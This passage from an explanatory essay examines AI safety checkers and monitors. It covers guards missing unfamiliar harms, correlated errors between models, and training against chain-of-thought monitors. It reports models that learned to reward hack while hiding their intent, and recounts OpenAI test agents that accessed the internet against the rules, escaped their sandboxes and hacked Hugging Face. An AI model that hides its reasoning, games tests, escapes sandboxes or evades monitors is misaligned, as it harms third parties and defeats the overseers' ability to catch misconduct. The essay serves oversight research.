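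This is an improvement, but three of the seven types still went almost entirely undetected. Perplexity helps most when much of the text is unusual, as in a long passage of flattery. A lie about a tool can consist of a few ordinary words, which barely change the average over the whole conversation.

Novelty detectors also flag harmless inputs that are unfamiliar. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, but the guard with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 of the Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut this to 7.6%, with no loss of detection. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms. That seems right once someone has noticed and reviewed the new kind of input, but each new language, file format or line of business could cause many more false alarms.

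The researchers tested whether training guards on more kinds of harm helps them catch unfamiliar ones. They trained guards on six of the seven missing types and tested them on the remaining one. To isolate the effect of variety, they compared each guard's catches with the combined catches of six guards that had each learned one extra type. Variety clearly helped with hidden tool use and scheming but made little difference for most types. A larger guard also helps, although a guard with 1.5 billion parameters and a novelty detector did at least as well as one 20 times its size without a detector.

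Another answer is to find new failures quickly after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from users' responses. A user who writes "I never asked you to delete that" provides evidence that no guard had at the time. OpenAI gave some staff a model built for long tasks, and it failed in ways that the company's tests before deployment had not covered (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*). OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access. With this approach, someone has to suffer each new failure once, which is acceptable for a lost file but not for every kind of harm.

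Exact rules avoid the problem. A gate for rule B isn't trained on data, so it adds an unfamiliar payment to the day's total like any other.

### Checkers that share the generator's mistakes

A checker that performs well on average can still be bad at checking a particular generator. Suppose a generator gets one answer in 100 wrong. If the checker misses a random 10% of the errors, one in every 1,000 answers will be an undetected error. But if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the generator, it might miss 60% of the generator's errors, and the rate would be six in 1,000. Testing the checker on other models' answers would not reveal this weakness.

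The extreme case is a model that checks itself. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (ICLR 2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested GPT-4, now an old model, on arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and planning. Its results generally got worse when it criticised its own answers and tried again, but improved a lot when a program with exact rules checked them. Asking again without detailed criticism until the program accepted an answer kept most of the benefit, so the improvement came mainly from the reliable verdict.

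Today's models check their own work much better than GPT-4 did, and training a model to verify its answers can make the answers safer. The experiment still clearly shows that the value of a second check depends on how well the checker can judge the answer.

Using a different company's model as the checker helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one test set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two models would agree 33% of the time by chance. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favour answers from models similar to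 themselves, extending earlier findings that models tend to favour their own outputs. They also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as models improve.

In the MOOD results, the five guards working together did slightly worse than a single guard. The researchers had hoped that the guards would score unfamiliar conversations differently, so that at least one would flag them, but their scores were highly correlated. The novelty detectors did better because they measured something the guards did not.

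AI companies often accept this risk. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that these monitors are now the main way companies oversee their internal agents. They propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its claims about monitoring, including the claim that the monitors can be trusted.

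Building the checker from the generator can also reduce the delay that checking adds. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) studies assistants that run on a user's own machine, where a separate guard model nearly doubles the time per token. Such an assistant spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so the processor has spare capacity. The paper's checker, ToRA, uses this capacity by running alongside the generator with the same weights. It shares the lower half of the generator's layers, adds small trained adjustments in the upper half, and reads the generator's stored representation of the earlier text instead of processing the text again. ToRA does not change what the generator writes.

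The experiment tested the method on a generator with 600 million parameters and compared it with a separate guard of the same size and a probe on the generator's activations. Alarm thresholds were set so that each checker flagged at most 5% or 1% of a set of safe replies.

| Checker | Unsafe replies caught (5% limit) | Unsafe replies caught (1% limit) | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard (Qwen3Guard-Stream) | 84.7% | 61.0% | 85.9% |
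| Probe (SingProbe) | 71.8% | 48.5% | 1.6% |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 59.5% | 3.5% |

ToRA also flagged harm slightly sooner, at a median of 5 tokens after it began instead of 7, and needed about 9 megabytes of extra memory, compared with about 2 gigabytes for the separate guard. The case for a checker like this is strong on a laptop or phone, where the realistic alternative may be no checker at all.

The test does not show whether ToRA misses the same harms as the generator. The replies came from existing benchmarks rather than from the generator, so the figures measure how well ToRA detects harm in general, not how well it catches this generator's own mistakes. Because ToRA processes the earlier text through the generator's representation, a prompt that makes the generator misinterpret a conversation could cause errors in ToRA too, whereas the separate guard processes all the text itself. Zibakhsh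 and colleagues also used that guard to mark where harm began in the training replies, so ToRA may have learned some of the guard's errors. A fairer test would count how often each checker misses harmful replies that the generator itself produces.

### Training the generator to satisfy the checker

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can catch misconduct that isn't visible in the final output. Developers may be tempted to use the monitor in training too, by penalising the model whenever its reasoning shows an intention to cheat.

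In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat by making the tests pass without writing code that did the job. A monitor read the model's reasoning, and training penalised the cheating that the monitor found. The model learned to cheat without making its intent obvious in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour.

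Training against a monitor can make silent cheating more common even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at hard tasks. It solves 20 honestly, fails at 40, cheats openly in 30 and cheats in 10 without mentioning it in its reasoning. The 60 attempts that pass the tests would all be rewarded, but a monitor cancels the reward for the 30 open cheats. Of the 30 attempts still rewarded, 10 are silent cheats. Training reinforces whatever is rewarded, so silent cheating becomes more common along with honest work. The monitor raises fewer alarms, so the training appears to have worked.

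*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects arguments on both sides of the debate that followed. (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning.) The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued against such training in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the "Most Forbidden Technique". He thinks developers should train only on a model's final output, and should use methods of examining how the model got there only for detection. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, extends the objection to judges of final outputs, because they also reward bad behaviour that looks good.

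Neel Nanda, who studies how models work internally, replies that all training uses some imperfect stand-in for the behaviour developers want. Human ratings, written principles and example answers can all be gamed, but developers use them anyway. He sees no fundamental reason to accept imperfect stand-ins based on outputs but forbid those based on internal evidence, and thinks that whether to train on internal evidence depends on facts researchers have not yet established. Internal evidence might also let developers train on things that outputs do not show, such as whether a model acted well only because it thought someone was watching.

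The post tentatively favours using more such signals in training. It notes that current models are fairly well behaved after years of training against judges of their outputs, and that a few results suggest strong and varied detectors may be safe to train against. One study it lists, from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that lie detectors can induce either honesty or evasion. The post also recommends deciding in advance which detectors to use in training and which to keep for evaluation.

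Keeping some detectors out of training seems sensible whichever side is right. In the example above, a second detector not used in the rewards might still find the silent cheats. Current models' good behaviour is weaker support for training against monitors than it first appears, because observers would also miss the misconduct that such training hides. But the experiment by Baker and colleagues does not show that every detector will fail in the same way. If the monitor had also caught nearly all the silent cheating, almost all the attempts left to reward would have been honest.

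Whether a detector fails also depends on how a developer uses it. The post cites Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. A developer who trains eight models and releases the one with the best score uses the detector for only one choice. But reinforcement learning applies the detector's score to a huge number of attempts, and each update can make undetected misconduct a little more likely.

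Probes might also fail if they are used in training, because the model could learn to cheat without producing the signal they detect. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear signal in models' activations that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. These probes are attractive for training because they don't depend on what the model writes. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of research papers, notes that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's work on probes in deployed systems addresses misuse by people, not evasion that arises from reinforcement learning.

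Training does less to weaken an exact gate. If the office assistant learns under a gate that enforces rule B, it may learn to plan its payments or look for another way to pay, but it can't learn to get 1,050 past a limit of 1,000.

### Nobody watching, or nobody seeing enough

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are environments cut off from the internet, and disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents began to communicate through a shared internal software store. They then used a previously unknown flaw in the store to escape their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

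METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated a hack lasting several days on an unsanctioned message board. METR is a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 took part in the attack. They were trying to obtain the answers to the test, as Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, explain. Jackson and Ford also list the warnings that OpenAI had beforehand:

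- In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June, an automated security alert led another team to evidence of the activity.
- On 5 July, an outage on the message board set off a formal security incident.
- On 11 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about another week to work out what was happening.

Cameron (2026) reports in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI and announced it before OpenAI knew who was responsible. OpenAI then said the incident pointed to a need for stronger alignment, stronger protections during tests and better monitoring of internal testing.

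OpenAI's technical report states that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards, however, and an attack is easier to recognise after the event. If the claim is right, the main problem was a missing checker rather than a poor one. OpenAI already had a checker for standard internal deployments, in which a model reviewed agents' actions and reasoning after each session ended. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described it in March, four months before the break-in. Detection would also not have been enough without a response, since two teams had found evidence before the outage and the agents carried on.

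The monitor would also have needed to see more than one agent. The plan became visible in the exchange between hundreds of sandboxes, so a monitor assigned to one sandbox would have seen only fragments of it.

OpenAI's October account of how it monitors its internal agents describes four automated layers, from activation probes to an automated investigation, followed by a human response. The system is meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to defeat it.

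Misses can compound in layers like these when each layer receives only what the previous one flagged. If each of the four automated layers passed on 95% of the real cases it received, about 81% would reach a human (0.95^4). Later layers cannot recover a case that the probes missed. The technical report on the Hugging Face incident draws a related lesson, that security controls for prevention, detection and mitigation should be independent of one another.

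Even a good external checker can't catch problems in activity it doesn't cover. A researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring with deep access to it. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reports that they found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring, and that no monitor covered reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. monika_j and Hobbhahn separate the claim that monitoring covers all internal uses from the claim that monitors would detect a rogue agent, and a developer can satisfy either one without the other.

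Monitoring a training run can turn the monitor into a training target. This happens if engineers discard the runs it flags or adjust the rewards until the alarms stop, even if the monitor's score isn't part of the reward. OpenAI's account includes a section on how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide their behaviour.

A monitor can also act too late. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for outside developers, its monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agent keeps working during the review. The monitor can stop a conversation, but a harmful action may already have gone through. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

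The investigation of the Hugging Face incident faced several of these problems at once. Three researchers had six days on site, and OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments on the message board. The researchers spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to read them. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did much of the reading. METR's report describes the AI agents that helped with the analysis as often unreliable.

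As a judge, Sol could have overlooked the same things as the agents if it had the same blind spots, and three people could not read enough to find out. This does not mean that Sol covered anything up. Another model had powered 95% of the agents, and people checked some of the findings. The researchers' understanding of the agents' aims also changed greatly when they received a much more complete dataset near the end, and a better judge could not have made up for the data they had been missing.

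Many monitors depend on the model's written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable as evidence. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research in which monitoring failed when the reasoning was the main clue that something was wrong. A monitor that also has strong evidence from the agent's actions depends less on its written reasoning.

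OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its earlier models. In the model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection and the model's underlying alignment as the main way to avoid harm in wide use, adding, "There is no substitute for this." That position makes sense for a product with very many users, because monitors will miss some cases. It is less reassuring when developers judge the model's alignment partly by reading its reasoning.

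Activations are another source of evidence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A description scores well only if it contains enough information for the reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The training does not require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers confirmed such findings with other methods. A tool like this could replace some of the evidence that written reasoning used to provide. However, it examines one model at a time, so someone would still have had to connect the activity of 1,200 agents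 to detect the plan on the message board.
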